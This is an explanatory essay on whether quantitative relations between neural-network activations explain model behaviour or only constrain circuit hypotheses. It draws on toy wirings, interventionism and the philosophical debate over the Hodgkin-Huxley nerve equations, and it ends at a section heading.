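# Do quantitative relations between neural activations explain what a model does, or only help to draw its circuits?

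## What activations, plotted relations and circuit diagrams are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look at the numbers inside a network while it runs, and often plot one quantity against another. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports quantities inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model, that track emotion concepts such as fear and calm. In one test, described in Anthropic's account of the work, a user tells the model that they took a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers changed only the size of the dose and took their measurements just before the model replied. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" quantity rose and the "calm" quantity fell, so a plot of one against the other would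 slope downwards. Does such a relation explain why the model responds as it does to a dangerous dose, or is it only evidence about some internal machinery that would be the real explanation?

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, with one number for each of its units, or neurons. A unit's number for a given input is its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(4) = 4 and ReLU(−1) = 0. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted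 sum. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, only the activations change from one input to the next.

A ReLU unit with two inputs p and q, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1 has the activation ReLU(2p − q − 1). For p = 3 and q = 1 the activation is 4, and for p = 1 and q = 2 it is 0. If q is held at 1 and p increases from zero, the activation stays at zero until p reaches 1, then rises by 2 for each unit increase in p. A single unit can therefore produce both a threshold and a fixed slope, where slope means how much one quantity changes per unit change in another. (A slope over an ordered progression, such as time, position in a text, layers or training steps, is a rate.) Proportionality is a stricter relation, in which one quantity is a constant multiple of the other. Above the threshold, the activation is 2p − 2, which has a constant slope but is not proportional to p.

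Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude use an architecture, the transformer, that puts this recipe inside a larger structure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the relevant block as

Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the list of activations at one position in the text, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is the nonlinearity (ReLU, in the original transformer). The block adds its result Δh to h and does not replace h. Attention modules, the other main component, add in information from other positions in the text. What an early layer writes can therefore stay available to every later layer. This matters for anyone who reads plots, since two activations deep in the network can rise and fall together because both draw on the same early quantity, with no path leading from one to the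 other.

### Features

Single units are often hard to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. So researchers also look at directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A direction's activation is the weighted sum of the units' activations. If a direction puts weight 0.6 on one unit and 0.8 on another, and those units have activations of 5 and 10, its activation is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The "afraid" quantity in the Tylenol test is the activation of a direction.

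A feature is a unit or direction that responds to some recognisable property of the input. The best-studied examples in *Zoom In* are curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Rotating an image that strongly activates one curve detector gradually lowers that detector's activation and raises that of the detector for the next angle. This, too, is a plotted relation between two internal quantities, and *Zoom In* gives it as one of seven arguments that the units detect curves.

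Barez and colleagues define a feature so that its activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Adopting that definition settles part of the causal question before any experiment, so the looser sense of "feature" is safer for asking what a plot can establish. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use "feature" both for something inside the network and for a property of the input, so "the curve feature" may be a unit or a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content, and activations belong to the vehicle.

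### Circuits and the drawings of them

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think carries out a particular task. The glossary to *Zoom In* defines a circuit's nodes as features and its edges as the weights between them. Activity in an earlier feature raises activity in a later one if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. In InceptionV1, a five-by-five grid of weights connects an early, cruder curve detector to a full curve detector at the same angle, with one weight for each relative position in the image. The strong positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, and the weights around them are small and negative or zero. The weights from early detectors for the opposite angle are negative throughout. Olah and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a procedure that checks each point along the curve for a piece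 of curve pointing the right way. They also set such weights by hand, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

Other researchers draw circuits more coarsely. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, a node can be a feature, a whole attention module or a whole layer block. An edge stands for "information flow or transformation" and need not have a number. A circuit diagram is therefore a drawing of labelled parts joined by arrows, sometimes with numbers on the arrows.

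Networks with the same circuit diagram can compute different functions if their weights or biases differ. InceptionV1, for example, has a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. A natural diagram of it has two arrows, from "windows" to "car" and from "wheels" to "car". Suppose, with invented numbers, that both weights are 1 and each input is either 0 or 1. If the bias is −1.5, the car unit computes AND, because it becomes active only when windows and wheels are both present. If the bias is −0.5, it computes OR, because either one is enough to activate it.

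Olah and colleagues noted a worry in the field that this sort of research is "too qualitative" to count as science, and replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. This is a fair defense of looking closely, but their own best example, the curve circuit, is persuasive because of the signs and sizes of particular weights.

### Mechanisms, explanations and interventions

The word "mechanistic" links this research to work in the philosophy of biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular ..." from starting conditions to an end state. Their standard example is the signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. The cells,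 molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. In their view, a mechanistic explanation shows how a phenomenon came about by describing its mechanism.

Biologists draw mechanisms with labelled arrows, and Machamer and colleagues hold that these diagrams explain through their arrows, because each one stands for an activity. If nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. They also count order, rate and duration as part of how a mechanism is organised, so a description with the right parts but the wrong timing is faulty. They give laws a smaller role. Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current, describes some of the activities in nerve transmission, but they attribute the explanation to the activities rather than to the regularity.

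The opposite of a mechanistic explanation is a phenomenal model, which reproduces or predicts a phenomenon without describing what produces it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the ideal gas law as an example. Because the law only describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related, it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated.

Machamer and colleagues confined their account to molecular biology and neurobiology and left open whether it applies to other sciences. There is also no sharp test for whether a neural network is a mechanism, because philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions for being one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. Later authors did apply the account to neural networks. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) lists neurons, filters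 and circuits as the entities of an image-recognition network and operations such as ReLU as its activities. The trained weights and the input image are the starting conditions, and the final class scores are the end state. The fit is good, but it depends on Rabiza's explicit assumption that neurons, which are mathematical abstractions, count as entities because they ultimately correspond to parts of the hardware.

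Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, apply the same ideas to language models. One could in principle write out a language model in full as one enormous mathematical function that includes every weight and gets every prediction right. They argue that this description would be useless, on its own, as an explanation of what the network does in a specific context, so precision is evidently not enough for an explanation.

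The main tool for finding out what produces what is intervention, which means setting an internal quantity from outside, letting the rest of the computation run, and observing the effect. Biologists do this with drugs and lesions, and in a neural network it takes a line or two of code. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes interventions on a small network in which the input X determines a first layer H₁, H₁ determines a second layer H₂, and H₂ determines the output Y. An experimenter can set one unit of H₂ to zero, or can patch a unit by copying in the value it had on another input. Both interventions override the equation for that unit and keep the others. The network has no internal randomness, so the same input and intervention always give the same result. A relation between two quantities is invariant if it still holds when an experimenter intervenes to change one of them.

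### One plot, three wirings

A toy network illustrates what a plot of two activations does not determine. The network has a single input x, which is never negative, and two activations of interest, A and B. It has three versions, and in each one A = x and the plot of B against A is the same line, B = 3A.

In wiring 1, B takes A directly as its input, with weight 3. Wiring 2 has a unit M between them, with M = ReLU(1.5A) and B = 2M. In wiring 3, B = 3x and no path leads from A to B, so the two activations vary together only because both depend on x.

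Let x = 2. Without intervention, A is 2 and B is 6 in every version, and M is 3 in wiring 2. If an experimenter sets A to 0, the results differ.

| | Wiring 1 | Wiring 2 | Wiring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | x → A → B | x → A → M → B | x → A, x → B |
| B with no intervention | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B after setting A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B after setting A to 0 and holding M at 3 | 0 (B does not depend on M) | 6 | 6 (B does not depend on M) |

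Setting A to 0 identifies wiring 3, where B doesn't change, but it can't distinguish wiring 1 from wiring 2, because B falls to 0 in both. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to set A to 0 while holding M at its earlier value of 3. In wiring 2, B then stays at 6, because A affects B only through M. Wiring 1 has no unit between A and B. Even if the network contained a unit that always equalled 1.5A but fed nothing into B, B would still fall to 0 with that unit held at 3. Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher James Woodward, say that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all other variables in the system stay fixed. By that rule, A is a direct cause of B in wiring 1, an indirect cause in wiring 2 and no cause in wiring 3.

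Setting A to −2, a value that no input produces, also distinguishes wiring 1 from wiring 2. B is a plain weighted sum with no ReLU of its own, so in wiring 1 it becomes −6, still three times A. In wiring 2, the ReLU cuts M off at zero, so B is 0. The relation B = 3A is therefore invariant in wiring 2 only as long as A is not negative. The original plot could not have shown this limit because x was never below zero.

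### Predicting, causing, explaining

When a plot shows a straight line, we can ask whether the relation lets us predict, whether it shows a cause, and whether it explains what the model does. These three questions are easy to confuse.

In all three wirings, anyone who knows A can calculate B exactly, provided nobody interferes. But being able to predict something is not enough to explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a standard example from philosophy. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow is no part of the reason the pole is that tall. Wiring 3 is somewhat similar, except that A and B are more like two shadows of the same pole, since neither causes the other.

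Interventions show what an activation causes, and careful studies test this separately. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), which studies networks that run auctions, first tests what predicts when a feature is active. It then multiplies the feature's activation by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and fits a slope to the responses to measure the feature's effect. Doing the same to the toy network at x = 2 would give B = 0, 3, 6 and 12 in wirings 1 and 2, and 6 every time in wiring 3. The slope would therefore show that the relation in wiring 3 is not causal, but it would not reveal M.

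A slope measured by steering a model, that is, by pushing its activations along a chosen direction, can show that the direction matters, but not what job it does or what lies between it and the answer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports slopes for how strongly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to steering along directions associated with moral concerns. The slope was 0.239 for care, 0.191 for fairness and 0.187 for sanctity, and a straight line accounted for more than 97% of the variation in each case. These results are causal and very regular, but the paper still calls the straight-line fit a "descriptive model". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make distinctions that support this caution. They separate information that is present in a network from information that the network uses, whether a component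 matters from the job it does, and the jobs of single components from the way those jobs fit together.

People can agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about whether B = 3A explains B. Philosophers have argued the point mostly over brains and cells, so its application to artificial networks is often by analogy. There are four main positions:

1. A quantitative relation only constrains hypotheses about the mechanism, so that B = 3A rules out some wirings, and the right wiring is the explanation.
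2. A relation explains if it survives intervention, which would make B = 3A explanatory in wirings 1 and 2 and not in wiring 3.
3. A circuit diagram explains only together with its numbers, because the arrow from A to B would look the same if the weight were 3 or 30.
4. A general law can explain without a circuit, by showing that a behaviour is to be expected across many networks whatever their wiring.

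## The view that quantitative relations only constrain hypotheses about mechanisms

On the mechanist view, B = 3A is a clue to the toy network's wiring, not an explanation of B. Philosophers developed this view for the nervous system and have debated it mostly through one example, the equations that physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe the electrical impulse in a nerve. The equations predict the impulse closely, but Hodgkin and Huxley knew very little about the molecules that made the equations hold.

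### Regularities and what produces them

The philosopher Jim Bogen objects to the old idea that explaining an event requires citing a regularity it belongs to. Bogen (2005), in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations*, argues that producing an effect is different from regularly accompanying it, and that generalisations have important uses in science other than explaining. Bogen (2007), in *Causally productive activities*, follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in taking the idea of a cause from particular activities such as pulling, scraping and burning. By this standard, the operation by which the network computes B from A explains B in wiring 1, and B = 3A only summarises the results. Activity and regularity are harder to separate here than in Bogen's examples, because the operation is itself a multiplication by 3.

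Carl Craver, who co-wrote *Thinking About Mechanisms*, developed a general account of when models explain. His *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) lists models that predict well but explain nothing. Ptolemy's astronomy predicts where the planets will be using circles that move along other circles, which nobody now believes exist. Balmer's formula, λ = 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4), gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. For n = 3 it gives about 6,562 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the wavelength of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. The formula doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at that wavelength.

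Someone could reply that these models do explain, whatever scientists may feel about them. Craver admits that examples can't settle the matter and offers a practical argument. A description of the mechanism lets us answer more questions about what would happen if things were different than a phenomenal model does, because it shows when the relations in the phenomenal model would fail. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap in the tube's floor. Three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept doing the same. Similarly, in wiring 2 of the toy network, one has to know about the ReLU in M to predict that B = 3A fails when A is negative.

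Equations also lack a causal direction. A pendulum's period T is given by T = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Lengthening a pendulum slows its swing, but the equation can be rearranged to give L in terms of T, so it is equally consistent with the false idea that the period determines the length. Craver concludes that an equation needs a causal interpretation before it can explain anything, though he doesn't deny that an explanation can take mathematical form.

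### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into what they call the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement. A model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and the mathematical dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. They argue that a model that fails this requirement only describes the phenomenon. Their test cases include models of how people coordinate movements of both hands and how cells in the visual system respond to light in different parts of their receptive fields.

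Taken literally, the requirement excludes any model with a variable that has no counterpart in the mechanism, which would rule out most useful models. Kaplan and Craver also state the point more loosely, in a passage that the philosopher Lauren Ross quotes in order to dispute it. They write that models have explanatory force "to the extent, and only to the extent" that they reveal a mechanism's causal structure. This version makes explanation a matter of degree and is easier to defend.

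A and B are real activations in all three wirings of the toy network, so the variables in B = 3A pass. The equation as a whole passes fully in wiring 1. It passes only partly in wiring 2, because A does cause B but the equation omits M. It fails in wiring 3, where the dependency corresponds to no causal relation. On this view, then, an equation that fits the activations can explain them, but only once somebody has shown what in the mechanism it describes.

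### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

A resting nerve cell keeps the inside of its membrane 60 to 70 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, or action potential, the voltage shoots up to about +35 mV, drops below its resting value and then recovers. Hodgkin and Huxley studied this in the giant axon, or nerve fibre, of the squid. Their main tool was the voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, wrote the total current through a patch of membrane as

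I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_l(V − V_l)

where V is the membrane's voltage relative to its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does. C is its capacitance, and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes over time. The other three terms are the currents of potassium ions, of sodium ions, and of a small leak made up of chloride and other ions.

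Each of these three has the form of Ohm's law, a conductance multiplied by a driving force. V_K is the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium, so V − V_K is the force driving potassium across the membrane. The constant g_K is the membrane's maximum potassium conductance, and n⁴ is the fraction of it available at a given moment. For sodium, that fraction is m³h. The leak conductance is constant.

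The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. For n the rule is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β are rates over time that depend only on the voltage. When a stimulus pushes the voltage past a threshold, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls and shuts off the sodium current, while n rises more slowly and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down.

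The potassium conductance is proportional to the fourth power of n, so doubling n multiplies the conductance by 2⁴ = 16. In Hodgkin and Huxley's measurements, with the voltage held 6 mV above rest, n settled at 0.448 and the conductance at 0.98 millisiemens per square centimetre. At 63 mV above rest, n was 0.891, nearly double, and the conductance was 15.30, or 15.6 times as high.

This agreement is not evidence for the fourth power. Hodgkin and Huxley couldn't measure n, so they calculated it by dividing each measured conductance by its maximum and taking the fourth root. The relation therefore holds by construction, and a cube would have held just as exactly with different values of n. Their evidence for the fourth power was the timing of the conductance changes. Potassium conductance rises with a delay after a step in voltage, but it falls without one when the voltage goes back. A single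 exponent gives both shapes. If n climbs from 0 towards 1 as 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ sets the time scale, n⁴ is still below 0.0001 at t = 0.1τ and reaches only 0.16 at t = τ. If n falls from 1 towards 0 in the same way, n⁴ is e^(−4t/τ), which has already dropped to 0.67 at t = 0.1τ. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement justified the complication.

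Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to voltage-clamp records alone, then calculated what the axon would do without the clamp. With no further adjustments, the results agreed well with the shape, height, threshold and speed of real impulses, and with the period after an impulse when the axon is hard to excite. The calculated exchange of potassium in each impulse was too large, an error they could not explain.

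### What the numbers excluded and what they left open

Hodgkin and Huxley started with the hypothesis that a negatively charged carrier molecule picks up a sodium ion and carries it across the membrane. If so, a change in voltage should set off a large outward current before any sodium came in. Their records showed no such current, so they gave up that mechanism, though they noted that some other kind of carrier was still possible.

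Hodgkin and Huxley also inferred a property of the mechanism from how steeply sodium conductance depends on voltage. The conductance grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 4 mV of change in voltage. By Boltzmann's principle, from statistical physics, the distribution across the membrane of a molecule with one charge should change by a factor of e for about every 25 mV at room temperature. Six charges acting together need only 25/6 ≈ 4.2 mV for the same change, so whatever controls the sodium conductance has to behave as if it carried about six charges. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), notes that this estimate turned out to be accurate.

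However, the slope constrained the mechanism without identifying what carries the charges. Hodgkin and Huxley thought the carrier could be one molecule with six negative charges, a long molecule with three negative charges at one end and three positive charges at the other, or six molecules with one charge each.

They had a similar choice over how the sodium current shuts off. They could have used one variable with a second-order equation, or two variables with first-order equations. The first option corresponded roughly to the particles that let sodium through changing chemically after they move, and the second to a separate particle moving in and blocking the way. They chose the second because it was simpler to apply.

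Hodgkin and Huxley also suggested a physical interpretation of n⁴. If potassium ions can cross only where four similar particles are all in position, and each particle has probability n of being in position, then n⁴ is the probability that all four are. But they warned against taking the equations' success as evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how permeability changes over time. Equations "of very different form" would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well.

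Craver treats this warning as an admission that the model doesn't explain. In his view n, m and h are like Ptolemy's circles, mathematical constructions that stand in for an unknown process. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who points out that a lookup table could have described the conductances instead. But in the next sentence, which Craver doesn't quote, Hodgkin and Huxley say they consider it established that fairly simple permeability changes in response to voltage are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had fitted. So Craver is wrong that they "insist that their model is not explanatory". However, they explain the impulse by a change in the membrane, and they say they don't know how the membrane brings that change about.

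### What research on channels added

*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (2025) points out that none of the 1952 papers refers to ion channels, and *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (2022) says it was still unresolved then how and where the currents crossed the membrane. In the following decade, Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille began to argue that ions pass through protein pores with gates. Hille recalled that at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications.

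Better instruments changed this. According to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed in 1976 that channels exist, using a recording technique called the patch clamp, and Roderick MacKinnon and coworkers crystallised a potassium channel in 1998. Researchers found that the potassium channel has four subunits, which change shape to open a water-filled passage, and that a ball on a protein chain can swing into a channel's mouth and plug it.

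With such details one can answer questions that the 1952 equations alone cannot settle. Craver writes that cutting the chain or changing the size of the ball would stop sodium channels from shutting off as they do. The equations include a variable for this shut-off, h, but one cannot tell from them what to cut. The parts also explain a faint movement of charge that accompanies the opening of sodium channels. This movement has no apparent role in signalling, but on the standard account it equals the charge that a coil in the protein carries as it rotates. Hodgkin and Huxley found no sign of such a current in their records.

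The four subunits match the power in n⁴, but Craver calls correspondences of this sort fortuitous. On his view, the match doesn't show that the equation had revealed the mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley's remark about the fifth and sixth powers supports him, since anyone who had inferred the number of parts from the best-fitting exponent might have expected five or six.

### Laws, gates and interventions

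The philosopher Marcel Weber holds that Hodgkin and Huxley's model did explain the nerve impulse. He first argued this while defending the covering-law account, on which one explains an event by deriving it from laws and starting conditions. He later moved closer to a causal account but kept a central role for physical laws. In *Causes without Mechanisms* (2006), Weber argues that the model is explanatory even though Hodgkin and Huxley fitted part of it to data and made false assumptions about the mechanism. He thinks so partly because it contains invariant generalisations, a criterion he shares with Woodward. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008), Craver opposes what Weber calls the heteronomy thesis, that explanations in biology get their force from the laws of physics and chemistry.

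Weber is right that a law can still explain when a constant in it is fitted to data, and Ohm's law does explain something here, since it determines the currents given the conductances and the driving forces. But the impulse has its shape because the conductances rise and fall in a particular order, and no physical law in the model yields that order. Weber concedes much of this when he grants, in a passage that Pence (2017) quotes in *Potential Controversies*, that the conductance part was "purely a result of curve fitting". His reply therefore works for the Ohm's-law part of the equation but doesn't answer Craver's view of n, m and h.

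Levy defends the terms that Weber gives up. He agrees with Craver that the model explains little about how a single molecule changes its conductance, but he argues that it does explain how changes in many molecules add up to an impulse in a whole cell. This explanation assumes only that the membrane contains many separate gates, each either open or shut and each letting through one kind of ion. The voltage sets the probability that a gate is open, and the gates don't influence one another. On this reading, n⁴ is the fraction of potassium gates that are open.

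Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 potassium gates. At 6 mV above rest, each gate is open with probability n⁴ = 0.448⁴ ≈ 0.04, so on average 400 are open. Each gate opens and shuts at random, but the number open typically differs from 400 by only about 20, or 5%. With a million gates, the typical difference is about 0.5% of the average. This is how the random openings and closings of many gates can produce the smooth conductance in the equations.

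Levy's main evidence is a 1980 study in which Sigworth and Neher recorded from single sodium channels in cultured rat muscle cells. The current through one channel switched on and off in steps, while the sum of several hundred such records resembled the smooth current of a whole cell. They showed this without knowing anything about a channel's structure. Levy adds that neuroscientists have extended Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to many other neurons by changing or adding currents. In 1971, for example, Connor and Stevens added a second potassium current to the equations to describe neurons in gastropods, the group that includes snails. Levy acknowledges that Hodgkin and Huxley never explicitly set out the picture of separate gates, though he finds it in several of their arguments.

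This is the most successful of the replies, but it amends the mechanist view more than it refutes it. Levy's reading describes parts (the gates), their activities (opening and shutting) and their organisation (working independently side by side), so it meets the looser form of Kaplan and Craver's requirement. It does refute the assumption that a model without molecular detail must be incomplete, because the answer to Levy's question is the same whether a gate twists or slides open.

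Pence disputes the claim that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no causal content, which Bogen had put most strongly. Bogen (2006), in *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model*, says much of the equations' importance comes from their role in extending results from squid axons to other neurons. In the published version, which Pence quotes, he calls the fitted equations "neither true nor false, neither explanatory nor descriptive". Pence replies that the equations imply definite results for interventions. For example, an experimenter should be able to change the voltage at which sodium stops flowing without changing the one for potassium, or to remove the shut-off of the sodium current and keep the current itself.

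Armstrong and two colleagues did the second of these in 1973, using enzymes inside the axon. Their results also showed that the model is wrong to make the shut-off depend directly on voltage. Pence uses this mistake as evidence for his side, since equations that can be wrong about an intervention must have causal commitments. Balmer's formula could not have been wrong in this way because, as Craver himself observes, it contains no variable that anyone could manipulate.

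Pence also answers the complaint about curve fitting. He argues that Hodgkin and Huxley were estimating the constants of a causal structure they had already assumed, whereas someone can draw a convenient curve through data without any view of what causes what. Some of their estimates were off. For instance, they raised m to the third power, but the sodium channel turned out to have four subunits. Pence compares this to being right that a thrown object broke a window but wrong about its speed.

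His argument refutes the comparison with Ptolemy, but it is weaker against Craver's claim that one can know what depends on what without knowing why. Craver's example is Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from water into glass. Changing the angle at which the beam arrives changes the bend as the law predicts, but the law doesn't explain why light bends. Craver grants that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations show real dependencies in the same way. Pence in turn accepts the word "sketch" for what the equations contribute to molecular biology. He thinks they explain the action potential if that means the voltage spike and the electrical effects around it, but not if it means everything the molecules do.

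The remaining disagreement is about how much detail an explanation needs. Pence points out that researchers still don't know all the central molecular details, and that "conformational change" now fills a gap much as "inactivation" once did. If any missing lower-level detail disqualifies an explanation, nobody has explained the action potential yet. Craver avoids this result by letting the purpose of a question decide how much detail a good answer needs. But by that standard, Hodgkin and Huxley had already answered some questions about the action potential in 1952. Singam and Saraswat, in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?* (2025), side with Craver because the model lacks details needed to control the action potential. They call it an incomplete explanation, which is a far milder judgment than Craver's comparison with Ptolemy.

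### Interpretability as a search for mechanisms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a similar view of artificial networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level (about the network itself, not the software around it), ontic (referring to real entities, not convenient idealisations), causal-mechanistic (following the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps) and falsifiable. They contrast such explanations with statistical ones, in which X explains Y whenever knowing X changes the probability of Y, and with explanations by general laws. The relation B = 3A would count as a statistical explanation of B in all three wirings of the toy network, including the one in which A has no effect on B.

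This is a definition of a research field, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that other kinds of interpretability can be useful too. It does not show that a quantitative relation explains nothing. Their measure of how well an explanation fits a network, explanatory faithfulness, also requires the explanation to give the right activations at each layer for the chosen inputs, as well as the right outputs.

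Matching activations is not enough to meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Suppose the true wiring is wiring 3 and someone proposes x → A → B. The proposal gives the correct values of A and B for every input, but its second arrow is false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later add that the explanation's causal structure must also be faithful, and only this condition rules the proposal out.

The demand for a chain without gaps also counts against many circuit diagrams. Craver warns that words such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode" and "represent" can be fillers, which name a role without describing what fills it. People who forget that a filler is provisional have "only an illusion of understanding". He adds that anything can go into a diagram of boxes and arrows. Craver was writing about neuroscience, but his warning also applies to a diagram of a language model in which an arrow runs from "detects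 danger" to "gives warning". That arrow would not fill the gap, with or without a measured slope. The filler may be easier to replace in a network than it was in the nerve in 1952, because researchers can read a network's weights, but it is disputable whether anything in a network corresponds to the nerve's hidden channels.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as life scientists study organisms, by working out how the parts are organised and what each contributes. They contrast this with partial dependence plots, a common way of summarising a whole model. To make one, a researcher sets one input feature, such as income in a model that assesses loans, to the same value for every case in a dataset and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. Kästner and Crook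 call such a plot "a far cry" from an explanation of the model's functional structure.

For example, suppose a model's output is p × q, and q is +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half. The partial dependence plot for p is flat because the two halves cancel, even though changing p changes the output in every case. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that p doesn't matter.

They also describe a real failure of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers stuck paper labels on objects, each naming a different object, and CLIP classified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. A method that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP classified the image by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

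This is good evidence that looking inside a model can explain what an input-output summary leaves unexplained. It is weaker evidence about plots of one activation against another, because these already involve looking inside. Kästner and Crook also set a high standard by asking for an account of how the whole model is organised. A relation between two activations could fall far short of that and still explain one behaviour.

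## The view that relations which survive intervention explain

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward gives an account of explanation called interventionism. On this account, to explain an outcome is to show what it depends on, so that one can work out how it would have been different if something else had been different. A single relation can explain an outcome in this way even if nobody has described how the whole system is organised.

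Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes Woodward's definition of explanation in full. An explanation of why a variable Y has the value y combines a generalisation that relates changes in another variable X to changes in Y with the statement that X has the value x. Both the generalisation and the statement must be at least roughly true. The generalisation must give y when an intervention sets X to x, and it must correctly give a different value of Y for some other value of X.

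In the versions of the toy network where A feeds into B, setting A to 1 lowers B from 6 to 3, as B = 3A predicts. That relation and A's value of 2 therefore explain why B is 6. Where A and B only share the input x, B = 3x still explains B's value, but B = 3A does not.

### The flagpole and its shadow

Woodward argued mainly against the covering-law account, and the standard counterexample to it is a flagpole and its shadow. A pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h/tan φ, where φ is the sun's angle above the horizon. The equation can also be written h = s × tan φ, so it doesn't show that the pole's height explains the shadow's length rather than the reverse.

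Woodward, in *Explanation*, accounts for the difference by what happens when someone changes each length. Replacing the pole with a 12-metre one lengthens the shadow to 12 metres. If the sun sinks to 30 degrees instead, the shadow grows to about 17.3 metres, but the pole is still 10 metres tall. The same test applies to the true generalisation that men who take birth control pills don't become pregnant. The pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

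The equation B = 3A can be rearranged in the same way, to A = B/3. But if A is 2 and feeds into B, setting B to 0 leaves A at 2, so A explains B but not the reverse.

This test depends on what counts as an intervention. Woodward requires that an intervention on X override X's other causes, affect Y only through X, and be statistically independent of anything that affects Y by another route. These conditions determine whether a plot of activation B against activation A, made by running a network on many inputs, shows the results of interventions on A. It does if the input affects B only through A, because changing the input is then an intervention on A. If the input also affects B by a separate path, changing it is not an intervention on A, though the plot can look the same.

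Buijsman points out that if an algorithm calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of a shadow does explain the algorithm's output, because the output depends on it. The direction of explanation follows the computation, even where this reverses the order of cause and effect in the world.

### How far a relation holds

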